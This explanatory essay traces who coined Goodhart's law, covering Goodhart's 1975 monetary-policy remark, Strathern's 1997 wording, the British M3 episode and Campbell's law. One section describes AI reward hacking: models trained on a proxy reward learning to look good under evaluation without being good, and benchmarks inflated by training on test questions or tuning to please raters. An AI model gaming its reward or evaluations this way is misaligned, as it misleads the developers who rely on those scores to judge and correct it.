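# Who said Goodhart's law? Its sources and its use in AI safety writing

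## One law, two sentences and three questions of credit

Goodhart's law is the adage that a number that has been a good guide to something tends to stop being one when people start basing decisions on it. Writers on AI safety cite it often, and often in the same words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a paper on how AI systems exploit the way their makers score them, gives that sentence as Goodhart's Law without naming who wrote it. *On the strength of goodhart's law* (Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2025), a paper for a workshop on AI alignment, introduces the same sentence as "an adage in policy-making".

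The law is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985, but he did not write that sentence. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published it in *Improving ratings* (1997), an article about the auditing of British universities. Goodhart's own sentence, from a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, is that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts "pressure" on it "for control purposes". Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, a paper about prediction algorithms, still give it as the text of the law.

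(Another version also circulates under Goodhart's name. socialscience.international's *Charles Goodhart* quotes it from page 96 of his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*: a statistical regularity that has held in the past will collapse "whenever a government seeks to rely on" it for control. This is the 1975 sentence with a government added and the "tend to" taken out.)

Strathern's 1997 sentence could pass for a paraphrase of the 1975 sentence, but the two do not make quite the same claim. The Cambridge mathematician Michael McIntyre wrote on a web page about the law (McIntyre 2000) that Strathern had restated it "more succinctly and more generally". Her sentence is certainly shorter, and it applies well beyond economics.

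The 1975 sentence says that a regularity tends to collapse. A regularity is a relationship between at least two things, in Goodhart's case the quantity of money and people's incomes. The 1997 sentence is about the quality of one measure and leaves out what is being measured, although a measure can only be good or bad as a measure of something. "Pressure … for control purposes" also covers any attempt to steer by a regularity, while a target is usually a level that somebody has to reach. Finally, "will tend to" allows for regularities that survive, a hedge missing from the 1997 sentence. These differences matter little in a passing mention, but they matter when somebody tries to prove or refute the law, because a single target that leaves its measure intact is a counterexample to the 1997 sentence but not to the 1975 one.

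Goodhart and Strathern both claimed that the trouble begins when someone uses a measure to control or to set a target. Popular glosses omit this condition and treat measuring alone as the problem. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* defines the law as the observation that measuring something inherently changes behaviour, and McIntyre compares it to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle.

### The idea, the words and the name

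Five people come into the story of the law.

- Charles Goodhart, economist, wrote the 1975 sentence after watching monetary targets fail.
- Donald Campbell, an American psychologist and social scientist, argued in a paper of 1976, and in earlier versions, that using an indicator for social decisions corrupts the indicator and distorts whatever it monitors. This is Campbell's law.
- Robert Lucas, an American economist, argued in 1976 that a relationship estimated under one policy need not hold under another, because people adjust. This is the Lucas critique.
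- Keith Hoskin, a British accounting scholar, published a reworded Goodhart's law in a book chapter of 1996.
- Marilyn Strathern, a British anthropologist, followed Hoskin and published the 1997 sentence.

"Who said Goodhart's law?" can mean who had the idea first, who wrote the words, or whom the law is named after.

The question of who named the law has the clearest answer and the oddest history. Goodhart named it after himself, as a joke. In *Goodhart's law* (2018) he recalls using the phrase as a "humorous, throwaway line" at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Other people then took it seriously, and it became a fixture of the social sciences, particularly in Britain. He sounds faintly rueful about this in an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, where he remarks that he is better known for the line than for "maybe hundreds of more serious academic articles".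 The name has stuck, and the second edition of the *Elgar Encyclopedia of Central Banking* includes an entry by Goodhart titled *Goodhart's law* (2025).

The publications show who wrote each sentence. Goodhart wrote the 1975 sentence. Strathern wrote the 1997 sentence, drawing heavily on Hoskin, whose version from a year earlier is nearly the same. Goodhart does not dispute Strathern's authorship. His paper *Goodhart's law* credits her with having "restated the same concept" and quotes her sentence as hers.

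Who had the idea first is the hard question, because the answer depends on how broadly one defines the idea as well as on dates. Goodhart has a good claim to the idea that a statistical relationship in the economy breaks down when a central bank uses it to guide policy, but he has far more competition for the broader idea that people manipulate the numbers by which others judge them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), probably the best-known attempt to sort the law into types, notes that Campbell's law "arguably has scholarly precedence". Goodhart himself holds that his law contains the core of the Lucas critique and is somewhat more general, since it also covers authorities who massage their own results to claim success. But Lucas had a worked-out analysis, while Goodhart describes his own basis for the law as "some limited empirical observation".

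"Goodhart's law" is an eponym, a name taken from a person, so a writer can correctly use it even if Campbell had the idea earlier and even if the sentence quoted with it is Strathern's. But saying that Goodhart said or wrote that sentence is a misquotation, because it attributes words to him that aren't his. Crediting him with an idea that Campbell had first would be a misattribution, which is a different and much more debatable mistake.

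AI papers can easily keep these things apart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) cites one source for the law's name and another for its wording. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes Goodhart's observation about monetary policy and then, separately, Strathern's generalisation of it.

### Picking pupils and coaching pupils

Four terms help in comparing these people's claims, and a school is a convenient example for defining them. The example is also relevant because, as FORRT notes, Strathern's sentence occurs in a remark about examination performance.

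Suppose an education ministry wants children to learn. Learning is hard to observe, so the ministry judges each school by its exam results. Learning is the goal, and the exam result is the proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Manheim and Garrabrant put this in symbols. The goal assigns each state *s* of a system a number *G*(*s*), which is how good that state is in the judgment of whoever is in charge, and the proxy assigns it another number *M*(*s*). The person in charge does not know enough to act on *G* and so acts on *M*. The "measure" in the 1997 sentence is *M*, and the sentence does not mention *G*.

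A school can improve its results by selection, which means choosing among existing options by their proxy score. In the simplest model, from Manheim and Garrabrant, the chooser sets a threshold *c* and keeps only the states where *M*(*s*) is at least *c*. The school does this when it enters only the pupils who do well in a mock exam. The alternative is intervention, which means changing the system's variables or the links between them, for example by coaching pupils for the test.

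Here are four pupils, with invented figures. Nobody at the ministry can see the column for knowledge.

| Pupil | Knowledge | Exam score | Exam score after coaching |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 80 | 75 | 84 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 86 |
| C | 60 | 55 | 85 |
| D | 50 | 50 | 83 |
| Average | 65 | 65 | 84.5 |

We start with selection and assume that the mock exam gives the same scores as the real one. If the school enters only pupils who score 70 or more, A and B sit the exam and the average score rises from 65 to 77.5. The candidates' average knowledge also rises, from 65 to 75, but only because C and D are excluded; nobody has learned anything. Selecting by a decent proxy therefore does find better candidates, though not as much better as their scores suggest. If the school raises the bar to 78, only B is left, with a score of 80 and knowledge of 70. The stricter bar has selected B for a lucky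 score and excluded A, who knows the most.

All four now sit the exam after their teacher has coached them only on the format of the questions. Their average score is now 84.5, but their average knowledge is still 65. The correlation between knowledge and score (1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which both rise together, 0 no linear relationship) has dropped from 0.88 to 0.40, and C scores higher than A despite knowing much less.

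Selection and coaching need different remedies. Selection did not change the link between knowledge and score across the four pupils, so the ministry can undo the distortion by requiring everyone to sit the exam. That would not help with coaching, because everyone already sat the exam. The ministry needs a different exam, since this one no longer separates the pupils who know the subject from those who don't.

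Intervention is not bad in itself. Teaching the subject well is an intervention that raises both the score and the knowledge. Even training in exam technique can be harmless. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine two tests whose scores are correlated, and a teacher who trains pupils in general test-taking skills. Pupils may do better on both tests while the correlation falls. This makes one score a less useful guide to the other, but they point out that the overall outcome need not be any worse. In their starker case, a teacher simply changes the grades, which moves the proxy and does nothing for learning.

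Real schools do all of this. The British teachers' magazine Tes summarises an argument by the education researcher Daniel Koretz, who describes a continuum. At one end is outright cheating, in which he includes both altering pupils' answers and removing pupils from the tested group. Further along is coaching pupils to recognise patterns in the questions, so that they get high marks without understanding. Koretz wonders where cheating stops and gaming the system begins. That is a moral distinction, and it differs from the one between selection and intervention. Removing pupils is selection, while altering answers and coaching are both interventions, even if people judge them differently.

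### Why a field about AI took an interest

AI safety covers harm from people who misuse AI systems and harm from systems that pursue something their makers never wanted. Goodhart's law bears mostly on the second, which researchers call the alignment problem. A computer trains a modern AI system by repeatedly adjusting the system's internal numbers to raise a score. Developers would like that score to measure exactly what they want from the system, but nobody knows how to write that down, so they use a proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* uses *r*\* for the true objective, which nobody observes, and *r̃* for the reward used in training, which developers build from judgements by humans or other AI models, or from automatic checks. The proxy goes wrong when it ranks outputs in a different order from the true objective. Early in training, outputs with a high proxy reward are better.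 Later the system can learn to look good under evaluation without being good, which is roughly the position of pupil C.

This should worry AI researchers more than it worries school inspectors because, as Manheim and Garrabrant point out, the size of the problem depends on how much power goes into optimising the proxy, and AI supplies a great deal of it. A teacher has a few months and a few tricks, whereas a training run can try a huge number of variations and keep whatever scores well.

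Developers face the same difficulty when they test a finished system. A benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is informative only while its scores correlate with the ability it was built to detect. *Why machines will still not rule the world* argues that if developers train on data that includes the questions, or tune a system to please its raters, the score increasingly measures the tuning.

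Some people in the field have since reworded the law in their own vocabulary. *Goodhart typology via structure, function and randomness*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety, gives as the "standard definition" a sentence that neither Goodhart nor Strathern wrote. According to this definition, "when a proxy for some value becomes the target of optimization pressure", it ceases to be a good proxy. The sentence has the same structure as Strathern's, with "proxy" in place of "measure", but it also includes the word "pressure", which is in the 1975 sentence and not in hers.

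## Goodhart's remark of 1975 and the British money supply

When Goodhart wrote the 1975 sentence, he had in mind a particular regularity that he had helped to establish. He came to the Bank of England in 1968 on a two-year secondment from the London School of Economics. Goodhart (1997) recalls in his memoir *Whither Now?* that he was in effect the only person there who knew the latest monetary theory well.

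Economists were then arguing about how much the quantity of money mattered. Monetarists, led by the American economist Milton Friedman, held that people keep a predictable amount of money for a given income, so a central bank can influence spending by controlling the quantity of money. The Bank's own economists mostly followed the Radcliffe Report of 1959, an official inquiry whose members doubted that the ratio of income to money was stable or even a useful idea. The Bank asked Goodhart and a colleague, Andrew Crockett, to investigate whether the demand for money in Britain was predictable.

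Their 1970 article, "The Importance of Money", rests on what economists call a demand-for-money function, an equation for how much money people and firms will hold. In its simplest form it looks like this:

log *M* = *a* + *b* log *Y* − *c r*

Here *M* is the quantity of money, *Y* is income and *r* is an interest rate. People hold more money when they earn and spend more, and less when high interest rates make it costly to leave money idle. The economist picks the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that best fit past data. If those values keep fitting new data, a central bank can decide how much money it wants and use the equation to work out the interest rate that should produce it.

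Goodhart and Crockett tried two measures of money, a narrow one called M1, which is roughly cash plus current accounts, and a broad one called M3, which adds deposits that earn interest. The relationship looked fairly stable for both. The Bank came to prefer M3, largely because its staff could trace changes in M3 to changes in lending.

### What the 1971 reform changed

British governments had restricted bank lending more or less continuously since 1939. By 1970 the authorities were setting ceilings on lending, while the big clearing banks ran an officially supported cartel that fixed interest rates on loans and deposits. John Fforde, a senior Bank of England official, attacked this arrangement in a paper written on Christmas Eve 1970. He complained that some banks would soon have spent longer under ceilings than the Second World War had lasted. *Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart,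 2014) reprints Fforde's paper alongside Goodhart's recollections.

The Bank published its plan on 14 May 1971, also under the title "Competition and Credit Control". The Bank proposed to abolish the ceilings and the cartel, and to influence lending through interest rates and its own dealings in the markets.

The Bank used the work on the demand for money as one of its arguments for the reform. If the demand for money was stable and fell when interest rates rose, the Bank could control the money supply by changing interest rates and did not need ceilings. Goodhart and Crockett had also found that imposing ceilings had no significant effect on M3, so the Bank told the Treasury that removing them should have little effect either. Goodhart later commented that this might have been right if the cartel had stayed.

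He had been less confident inside the Bank. In October 1969 he argued that the authorities should keep the power to cap the interest rates banks offered on deposits, to prevent a bidding war. In February 1971 he warned that the reform would make people switch large and unpredictable amounts between kinds of deposit, and that these shifts would mean little for the economy. He wrote that "we should be misled" by continuing to use M3, and recommended concentrating on M1.

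He also listed the obstacles: M3 was "currently hallowed as the 'official index'", the International Monetary Fund's preferred measure of credit was tied to M3, not M1, and the Bank lacked adequate monthly figures for M1. The paper sent to the Treasury softened his advice about M1 and left out the cap.

### Borrowing in order to deposit

The cartel had pegged both the rate on loans and the rate on deposits. The gap between them, the spread, had therefore been constant throughout the period that the economists studied. They included interest rates in their equations but left out the spread, and they could hardly have done otherwise, since nobody can estimate the effect of something that never changes. With the spread *s* included, the equation would have been:

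log *M* = *a* + *b* log *Y* − *c r* − *d s*

While the spread *s* is constant, *d* times *s* is also constant and becomes part of *a*. The equation can fit past data very well without showing that *d* exists. When the spread changes, the predictions are wrong by *d* times the change.

After 1971 the clearing banks competed for market share by offering higher rates on deposits while keeping loan rates low. This narrowed the spread between the two rates, which inflated M3. Suppose a company has £1 million on deposit, an unused overdraft and a bill for £1 million. If it pays from its deposit, the money moves to its supplier's account, and total deposits and total lending stay the same. If it pays with the overdraft, the supplier's account still gains £1 million but the company keeps its own deposit, so lending and M3 both rise by £1 million.

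The company's choice depends on the spread. With loans at 8% and deposits at 5%, using the overdraft costs it £30,000 a year more than using the deposit. With loans at 10% and deposits at 9.5%, the difference is only £5,000, which its treasurer might pay to keep some cash in hand.

At times in 1972 and 1973 the spread turned negative, and some companies could then profit by borrowing money just to deposit it. Officials called this the "merry-go-round". Here is what happens, with invented interest rates, when a company borrows £1 million for three months and puts it straight into an interest-bearing deposit:

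| Situation | Loan rate | Deposit rate | Interest paid | Interest earned | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cartel's fixed spread | 8% | 5% | £20,000 | £12,500 | £7,500 loss |
| Narrow spread | 10% | 9.5% | £25,000 | £23,750 | £1,250 loss |
| Negative spread | 10% | 11% | £25,000 | £27,500 | £2,500 profit |

In the last row, the company gains £2,500 without making or buying anything. Bank lending and M3 have each risen by £1 million, but M1 is unchanged because it excludes this type of deposit. The company can repeat the process up to its overdraft limit, and it can borrow from one bank and deposit the money at the same bank or another.

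One of the Bank's new controls, the call for Special Deposits, made things worse. The Bank could order banks to place funds with it, to leave them less money to lend. Banks that were short of funds bid harder for deposits, and the spread narrowed again.

Goodhart quotes an official study by a Mr Walsh of how far the forecasts missed. In the first six banking months of 1973–74, M3 rose by £3,700 million, an annual rate of almost 30%. This was £1,000 million more than forecast, mainly because the forecasters had underestimated the growth of bank lending by £890 million. Walsh attributed perhaps a third of the error to the merry-go-round, which had restarted in July and August. He thought that underlying credit was also growing much faster than expected.

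So the merry-go-round explains only the smaller part of the error. Goodhart maintains that much of the growth in M3 was artificial. If so, the ordinary substitution of overdrafts for deposits must also have mattered a good deal, but he gives no separate figure for it. Critics at the time blamed lax policy, and Goodhart accepts that there was an unsustainable boom in 1972–73 and that monetary conditions contributed to it.

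The best evidence for his account is that M1 stayed close to what the earlier equations predicted. M1 was exposed to the same boom and rise in interest rates as M3, and its growth slowed in 1973 as rates went up. If the link between money and spending had collapsed generally, M1 should have departed from the predictions too. A change in how attractive interest-bearing deposits were would mainly affect M3, which is what happened.

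Later events also fit Goodhart's account. In November 1973, with interest rates at 13%, the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted the Bank to slow monetary growth without raising rates further. Goodhart proposed penalising banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too fast, in a paper he says he wrote "in a deeply cynical spirit". The scheme, which a colleague named the "corset", began at the end of the year, and M3 growth slowed rapidly. But the property boom collapsed at about the same time and would have reduced borrowing anyway.

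### A joke in Sydney

By 1975 economists in other rich countries had also seen their equations fail. In July of that year the Reserve Bank of Australia held a conference on monetary economics in Sydney and invited Goodhart, along with the American economists James Tobin and Richard Cooper. According to Goodhart's memoir, he had noticed that the equation for the central bank's preferred measure was almost always the one that broke down most emphatically. He based a "jocular footnote" about Goodhart's law on this observation.

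The text around the 1975 sentence makes it clearer that Goodhart was joking. Alec Chrystal and Paul Mizen, two British economists, wrote a history of the law for Mizen (2003), *Central Banking, Monetary Theory and Practice*, a collection of essays in Goodhart's honour. *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* (2025), a blog post, reproduces their quotation of the passage, which begins "Ignoring Goodhart's law" before explaining what the law is. Goodhart mentioned the law to set it aside and continue his argument, though people now quote the sentence as a warning.

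Goodhart was a little too modest about what he knew in 1975 when he dismissed his remark as a throwaway line in the encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*. He had no general theory of why regularities collapse, but in a note to the Bank's governors of 9 November 1973 he had attributed the collapse of the M3 regularity mainly to the pattern of interest rates.

### Which paper to cite

Goodhart had two papers in the Sydney conference volumes, and writers have cited both for the 1975 sentence. The correct source is "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the volumes, notes in its bibliography that this paper contains the first reference to what became Goodhart's law. It attaches no such note to the other paper, "Monetary Relationships: A View from Threadneedle Street".

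The two papers are easy to confuse. *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving* cites "Monetary Relationships" at pages 1 to 20 of the first volume, but the library record for *Problems of monetary management* (Goodhart, 1975) lists the same page range.

| Publication | Date | Relation to the 1975 sentence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Problems of Monetary Management", in *Papers in Monetary Economics*, volume I, Reserve Bank of Australia | 1975 in library records, 1976 in the publisher's bibliography | First appearance |
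| "Monetary Relationships", in the same volume | The same | Cited for it by mistake |
| "Problems", in Anthony Courakis (ed.), *Inflation, Depression, and Economic Policy in the West* | 1981 | Reprint |
| "Problems", in Goodhart's *Monetary Theory and Practice* | 1984 | Reprint that Goodhart recommends |

The notes to the reprint in Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, refer to an article from November 1980, so somebody revised at least the notes after the conference. The Sydney volume is the better citation for what Goodhart published first, though a writer can add the 1984 book because readers are more likely to find it. His later comments are in *Goodhart's law*, on pages 224 to 225 of the encyclopedia's 2025 edition.

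The other wording, which mentions a government, is better sourced than most misquotations. Goodhart gives it himself in the 1997 memoir, citing page 96 of the 1984 book. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) has nearly the same wording, with the same page number. In the encyclopedia entry, however, he cites the 1984 book for the 1975 sentence. Most likely, he paraphrased himself in 1997 and other people copied the paraphrase along with the reference. The 1975 sentence is the better one to quote, but it is also correct to attribute the other version to Goodhart if it is dated 1997.

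### Was M3 a target when it failed?

In the encyclopedia entry, Goodhart explains the law by describing how central banks adopted monetary targets in the early 1970s. He says each bank tended to choose the measure with the steadiest past relationship to incomes, and that the relationships then broke down worst for the chosen targets. His dates are wrong, so the British case is not the perfect example of the 1997 sentence that his account would make it.

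The equation for M3 failed in 1972 and 1973. Control of the money supply became an internal objective of the Bank only in 1974, and the government first published a target in 1976, during a crisis over the pound. *The long road to 1981*, a chapter on British monetary targets that draws on official papers, says the authorities seemed to care little about any form of monetary control before 1974. According to Goodhart, the first central bank to publish a target was West Germany's, in 1974, followed by the American one in 1975, but the equations were already failing between 1972 and 1974.

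The memoir more accurately describes the measure that failed worst as each central bank's "preferred monetary indicator". M3 was certainly that in Britain. The Bank watched and forecast it but did not commit to a numerical target.

The relationship broke because the rules changed. Once the cartel had gone, banks were free to narrow the spread, and they would have had the same reason to do so if nobody at the Bank had ever looked at M3. Goodhart's warning of February 1971 strongly supports this reading, because he predicted from the reform alone, before there was any target, that M3 would be misleading.

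Popular retellings tend to say that banks were responding to a target. In Radix UK's account, bankers change their behaviour to meet it and please their superiors. In *Goodhart's Law, or duck-shoving*, banks respond to an inflation target by creating instruments that the measure misses. Neither account describes 1972–73, when banks were competing for market share and M3 grew because it counted the new deposits.

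This is less of a problem for the 1975 sentence than for the 1997 one, because the 1975 sentence mentions control and not targets. The Bank had relied on the estimated relationship, first to justify the reform and then to run the new system through interest rates. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999), a dialogue for economics students, applies the law to regularities that are genuine but depend on the institutions of the time. In Steele's example, sales of wedding rings may well predict births, but if a government restricted sales to slow population growth, couples would marry without rings or have children without marrying. Steele also quotes Goodhart, without a date, as saying that past relationships depended on the policy aims of their period and might not outlast them.

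M3 fits that description, with the cartel as the institution. But on this reading, "pressure" has to cover almost any change in how the authorities manage the economy, which makes the law hard to distinguish from the more ordinary observation that an equation may fail when conditions change.

The international pattern is Goodhart's only evidence that a central bank's interest in a measure does some damage of its own. It is suggestive but thin, because he gives no table of countries or sizes of error, and these were years of oil shocks and rapid inflation. Chance could also explain the pattern. If each central bank chose the measure with the best record, some of those records were probably lucky, and the luckiest would tend to worsen most, even if nobody reacted to being measured. The same thing happened when the school in the earlier example raised its bar and selected pupil B for a flattering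 score. Chance may not explain the British case, however, because the memoir gives a different main reason for preferring M3, which is that its movements were easy to trace to lending.

### The law and the Thatcher government

After the 1976 crisis the Labour government made M3 a target in earnest. It published monetary targets and brought back the corset, which had worked rather well the first time. But by then the banks had learned to get round it by channelling credit outside the deposits it restricted. In this case the pressure did distort the figures, since M3 looked smaller because business had moved elsewhere.

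Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives won the 1979 election and made a target for sterling M3, the part of M3 held in pounds, the centrepiece of their financial strategy. They were warned by the Bank, "not least by myself" as Goodhart puts it, that the link between M3 and incomes was too unreliable to base the strategy on. Ministers published exact targets without caveats because they wanted the policy to look firm.

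They had some grounds for their faith in M3. It had surged in 1972–73, before the inflation of the mid-1970s, which peaked at over 25%, and its growth had later slowed before inflation did. Most British monetarists concluded that broad money was the measure to watch, so the episode that Goodhart remembered as the failure of his equation had strengthened their conviction.

In October 1979 the government abolished controls on moving money abroad. Banks could now avoid the corset by doing business overseas, so it had to be abolished too, in the summer of 1980. Goodhart and his colleagues expected sterling M3 to rise by a little over 2% in a month as hidden business returned to the banks, but it rose by nearly 5%. Goodhart writes that this left Thatcher unsure whether the Bank's staff were "fools or knaves".

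Sterling M3, which the government had targeted in order to bring down inflation, kept growing faster than planned in the early 1980s. Bank officials waited anxiously for people to spend the extra money, but they never did, and inflation fell at almost exactly the rate the government had wanted.

This looks much more like Goodhart's law than the events of 1972–73 do, but it isn't a clean test either. The target coincided with the end of exchange controls and of the corset, which would have disturbed M3 even without a target. The relationship between sterling M3 and incomes changed in 1979 itself, so we can't use the timing to separate the target's effect from that of deregulation.

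Some monetarists blamed the choice of measure. Alan Walters, Thatcher's economic adviser, and the Swiss-based economist Jürg Niehans argued that narrow money was the better guide and that, by this standard, policy in 1979–80 had been, if anything, too tight. American experience is evidence against switching measures as a general cure, because the Federal Reserve was having similar trouble steering by M1, which had behaved well in Britain in the early 1970s, when the Bank was not steering by it. This comparison is probably the best evidence in this history that control itself spoils a statistical regularity, but it covers only two countries in different decades, and American banking rules were changing too.

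(Goodhart likes to quote a Canadian central banker's remark that "we did not leave the monetary aggregates; they left us". In the memoir the speaker is John Crow. In the encyclopedia entry it is Gerald Bouey, Crow's predecessor as governor of the Bank of Canada, and the wording has changed slightly.)

By the mid-1980s the law had become a way to mock the policy. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986), a note on Goodhart's appointment to the board of a City firm, calls sterling M3 the prime example of a statistic that is accurate until someone uses it for control. It adds that the chancellor had just set sterling M3 a target so ludicrous that everyone would ignore it, and that by Goodhart's law the figure would therefore doubtless become reliable again.

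Central banks have since largely given up on targets for money and now target inflation directly. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, takes this as the proper lesson of the episode. (He says the measure that broke down was M0, the narrowest one, but it was M3.) On his reading, the trouble came from targeting something that had merely moved together with what the government cared about, and Goodhart did not object to targets as such. A thermostat, for example, both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. Davies concedes that people can also game a direct target, but he regards that as a wider problem than the one Goodhart encountered.

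Most people who cite the law now have that wider problem in mind. *Explaining Goodhart's Law*, from the free-market think tank the Adam Smith Institute, recalls how clever people used the law to mock Thatcher's monetary targets. The institute complains that the same people went on to set targets for child poverty and emergency room waiting times, which led hospitals to keep patients waiting in ambulances.

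## Campbell's law and the case that it came first

Hospitals that keep patients waiting in ambulances to meet a target are a better example of Campbell's law than of what Goodhart saw happen to M3. Donald Campbell worked on evaluation research, the study of whether social programmes do what their designers intended. He wanted governments to run reforms as experiments and drop the ones that failed, which required figures they could trust. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) discussed the methods of this work for nearly fifty pages before he stated the law.

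### Two laws in one sentence

Campbell wrote that the more people rely on a "quantitative social indicator" to make social decisions, the more "corruption pressures" will act on it and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt" the very processes that it should be monitoring. He called these two pessimistic laws and said they held "at least for the U.S. scene", though one of his examples is Soviet.

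The four pupils in the earlier example show why he counted two. Coaching raised their scores but left their average knowledge at 65, so it corrupted only the indicator. If the teacher had cancelled lessons to make time for coaching, and average knowledge had dropped to 60, the exam would also have made the school's teaching worse, which is Campbell's claim about the process.

Strathern's 1997 sentence covers only the indicator. It would be just as true if the ministry was misinformed but the pupils were learning as much as ever. *Goodhart's and Campbell's Law are different*, a blog post that uses Strathern's sentence as Goodhart's law, draws a similar contrast between the value of a measure and the corruption it causes. The post also quotes Cat Hicks's remark that people in the technology industry who mention Goodhart's law mostly mean Campbell's.

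Campbell's claim was also more cautious than the 1997 sentence. He treated the problem as a matter of degree, and he predicted pressure to corrupt the indicator, which honest officials may resist. He said the American cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, although he had already listed it among the indicators that guide decisions, and he wanted researchers to find out what protected it. But a claim about pressure is hard to refute unless someone can measure the pressure separately from the corruption.

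### Campbell's evidence

Campbell took his evidence seriously but admitted that it was "predominantly anecdotal". He considered one case, from Texarkana on the Texas-Arkansas border, especially clear-cut. In an experiment in "performance contracting", private contractors gave extra teaching to children who had fallen behind and were paid according to how much each child's test score rose. An outside evaluator found that the contractors were teaching the answers to questions from the final test. They replied that everyone had agreed to define the goal as a higher score on that test.

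Campbell thought that achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers were aiming at general competence. But "when test scores become the goal of the teaching process", he wrote, they "lose their value as indicators of educational status" and also distort education. This is very close to the 1997 sentence, which was also about exams, but Campbell wrote it two decades earlier and included the harm to education.

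He had heard rumours of subtler tricks in similar programmes. Some staff supposedly gave the initial test in a way that kept scores low, so that pupils would show larger gains later. Others admitted only the lowest scorers, some of whom had just had a bad day and would have scored higher the next time without any teaching.

Campbell's police example comes from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Some American authorities judged police departments by their clearance rate, the share of recorded crimes that they solved. Suppose, with invented figures, that residents report 100 burglaries and the police solve 20, a clearance rate of 20%. If officers don't record 20 of the unsolved burglaries, the rate rises to 25%. If a burglar already in custody then confesses to 12 of the recorded unsolved burglaries, it rises to 40%, although the police have caught nobody new.

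Skolnick found that police and prosecutors rewarded such confessions. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by admitting to more unsolved burglaries, and Skolnick believed many of these confessions were false. Both of Campbell's claims hold here, because the clearance rate was wrong and the courts gave lighter sentences to people who admitted to more crimes.

Campbell also said that President Nixon's crackdown on crime had mainly corrupted the crime statistics. One of the studies he relied on became Seidman and Couzens's *Getting the Crime Rate Down* (1974), which explains how easily this could be done. The FBI's headline index was the total of seven kinds of crime, and it included a theft only if the goods were worth $50 or more. Police had to estimate the value of goods they couldn't examine, and an officer could keep a theft out of the index by valuing them at $49. The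 index gave a murder the same weight as a $50 theft, so undervaluing the goods in one theft could offset the addition of one murder.

Officers could also reclassify a burglary as vandalism, or ignore the break-in and record a small theft. Robbery was harder to play down because the victim was a witness. But Seidman and Couzens cite a press report that Baltimore police recorded one robbery as a simple theft without injury, although the victim said he had been punched repeatedly and was wearing a bloodstained bandage when the officer interviewed him.

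In several of Campbell's other cases, nobody needed to falsify anything:

| People judged | What their superiors counted | What they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employment office staff | Cases handled | Held quick, ineffective interviews |
| Employment office staff | People placed in jobs | Concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected those who most needed help |
| Soviet factory managers | Monetary value of output | Made a single product, to avoid stopping to retool |
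| Soviet factory managers | Weight of output | Made the heaviest items, such as the largest nails |
| Soviet factory managers | Number of items | Made the easiest items, such as the smallest nails |

The factory did produce that weight of nails, so the figure was accurate. But it had become a poor guide to the factory's productivity, and customers could not get the nails they needed. Campbell notes that all three factory figures had been useful summaries before officials made them goals.

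Campbell's most dramatic example came from the Vietnam War. Early estimates of enemy casualties were impossible to verify and too large to believe, so the American military introduced the body count, a deliberately cautious figure that included only bodies left on the battlefield. But commanders began to judge battalions by it, and having bodies to count became a goal in itself. Campbell blamed this for Lieutenant Calley's part in the massacre at My Lai, but he gave no evidence about Calley's motives, so that claim is speculation. The rest of the example is useful to reformers because it shows that the replacement for a bad indicator can also be corrupted.

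Only one of Campbell's cases compares an indicator that people used with one that they mostly didn't. In Chicago, elaborate safeguards protected the vote count and hardly any protected the census, yet people trusted the census more. Campbell thought they were right, because votes had long determined who got jobs, money and power, whereas politicians had made little use of census figures until recently. This is the right kind of comparison for testing his law, but his only evidence was the reputations of the two counts, and he didn't estimate the errors in either.

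### What Campbell had written by 1975

Jeffery Rodamar made the case for Campbell's priority in "There ought to be a law! Campbell versus Goodhart", a short 2018 article in the statistics magazine *Significance*. He argued that Campbell had been formulating versions of the law since 1969, six years before Goodhart's remark in Sydney. Whether this shows that Campbell came first depends on how much of the law those versions contain.

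Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, warned advocates of social indicators about "politically motivated changes in record keeping that will follow upon their public use". He added that the indicators would tend to become "the goal of social action" in place of the problems they imperfectly indicate. His evidence included Chicago, where recorded petty thefts rose from about 10,000 a year to about 30,000 after Orlando Wilson reorganised the police. Wilson had predicted the rise, because his officers would start recording complaints they used to leave out. The homicide figures barely moved, and Campbell remarked that some measures are more susceptible than others.

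Campbell predicted that the changes "will follow", which is stronger than a worry. This prediction is about half of the law. He said the indicator would be corrupted, but not that the corruption grows with use, and his point about goals concerned misdirected effort more than damage to the process itself. He also didn't claim the warning about records as his own discovery, and cited a 1967 work by the sociologists Etzioni and Lehman for it.

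He wrote another version in 1971 as the basis for two conference talks. It circulated widely, but the original text reached print only twenty years later, as Campbell (1991), *Methods for the Experimenting Society*. In it he stressed that indicators would probably "change in validity" when people began to base social decisions on them. That is close to both the first half of his law and the 1997 sentence, except that he thought validity could improve as well as worsen. He explained that officials whose records come under scrutiny might keep them better, or might keep them "more defensively and biasedly".

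Campbell proposed an experiment to find out. Researchers would visit half of the government agencies with regional offices in Chicago and copy their records. A year later they would compare the quality of those records with that of records at the unvisited agencies. So in 1971 he still regarded the direction of the effect as an open question, and he was stating a hypothesis rather than a law.

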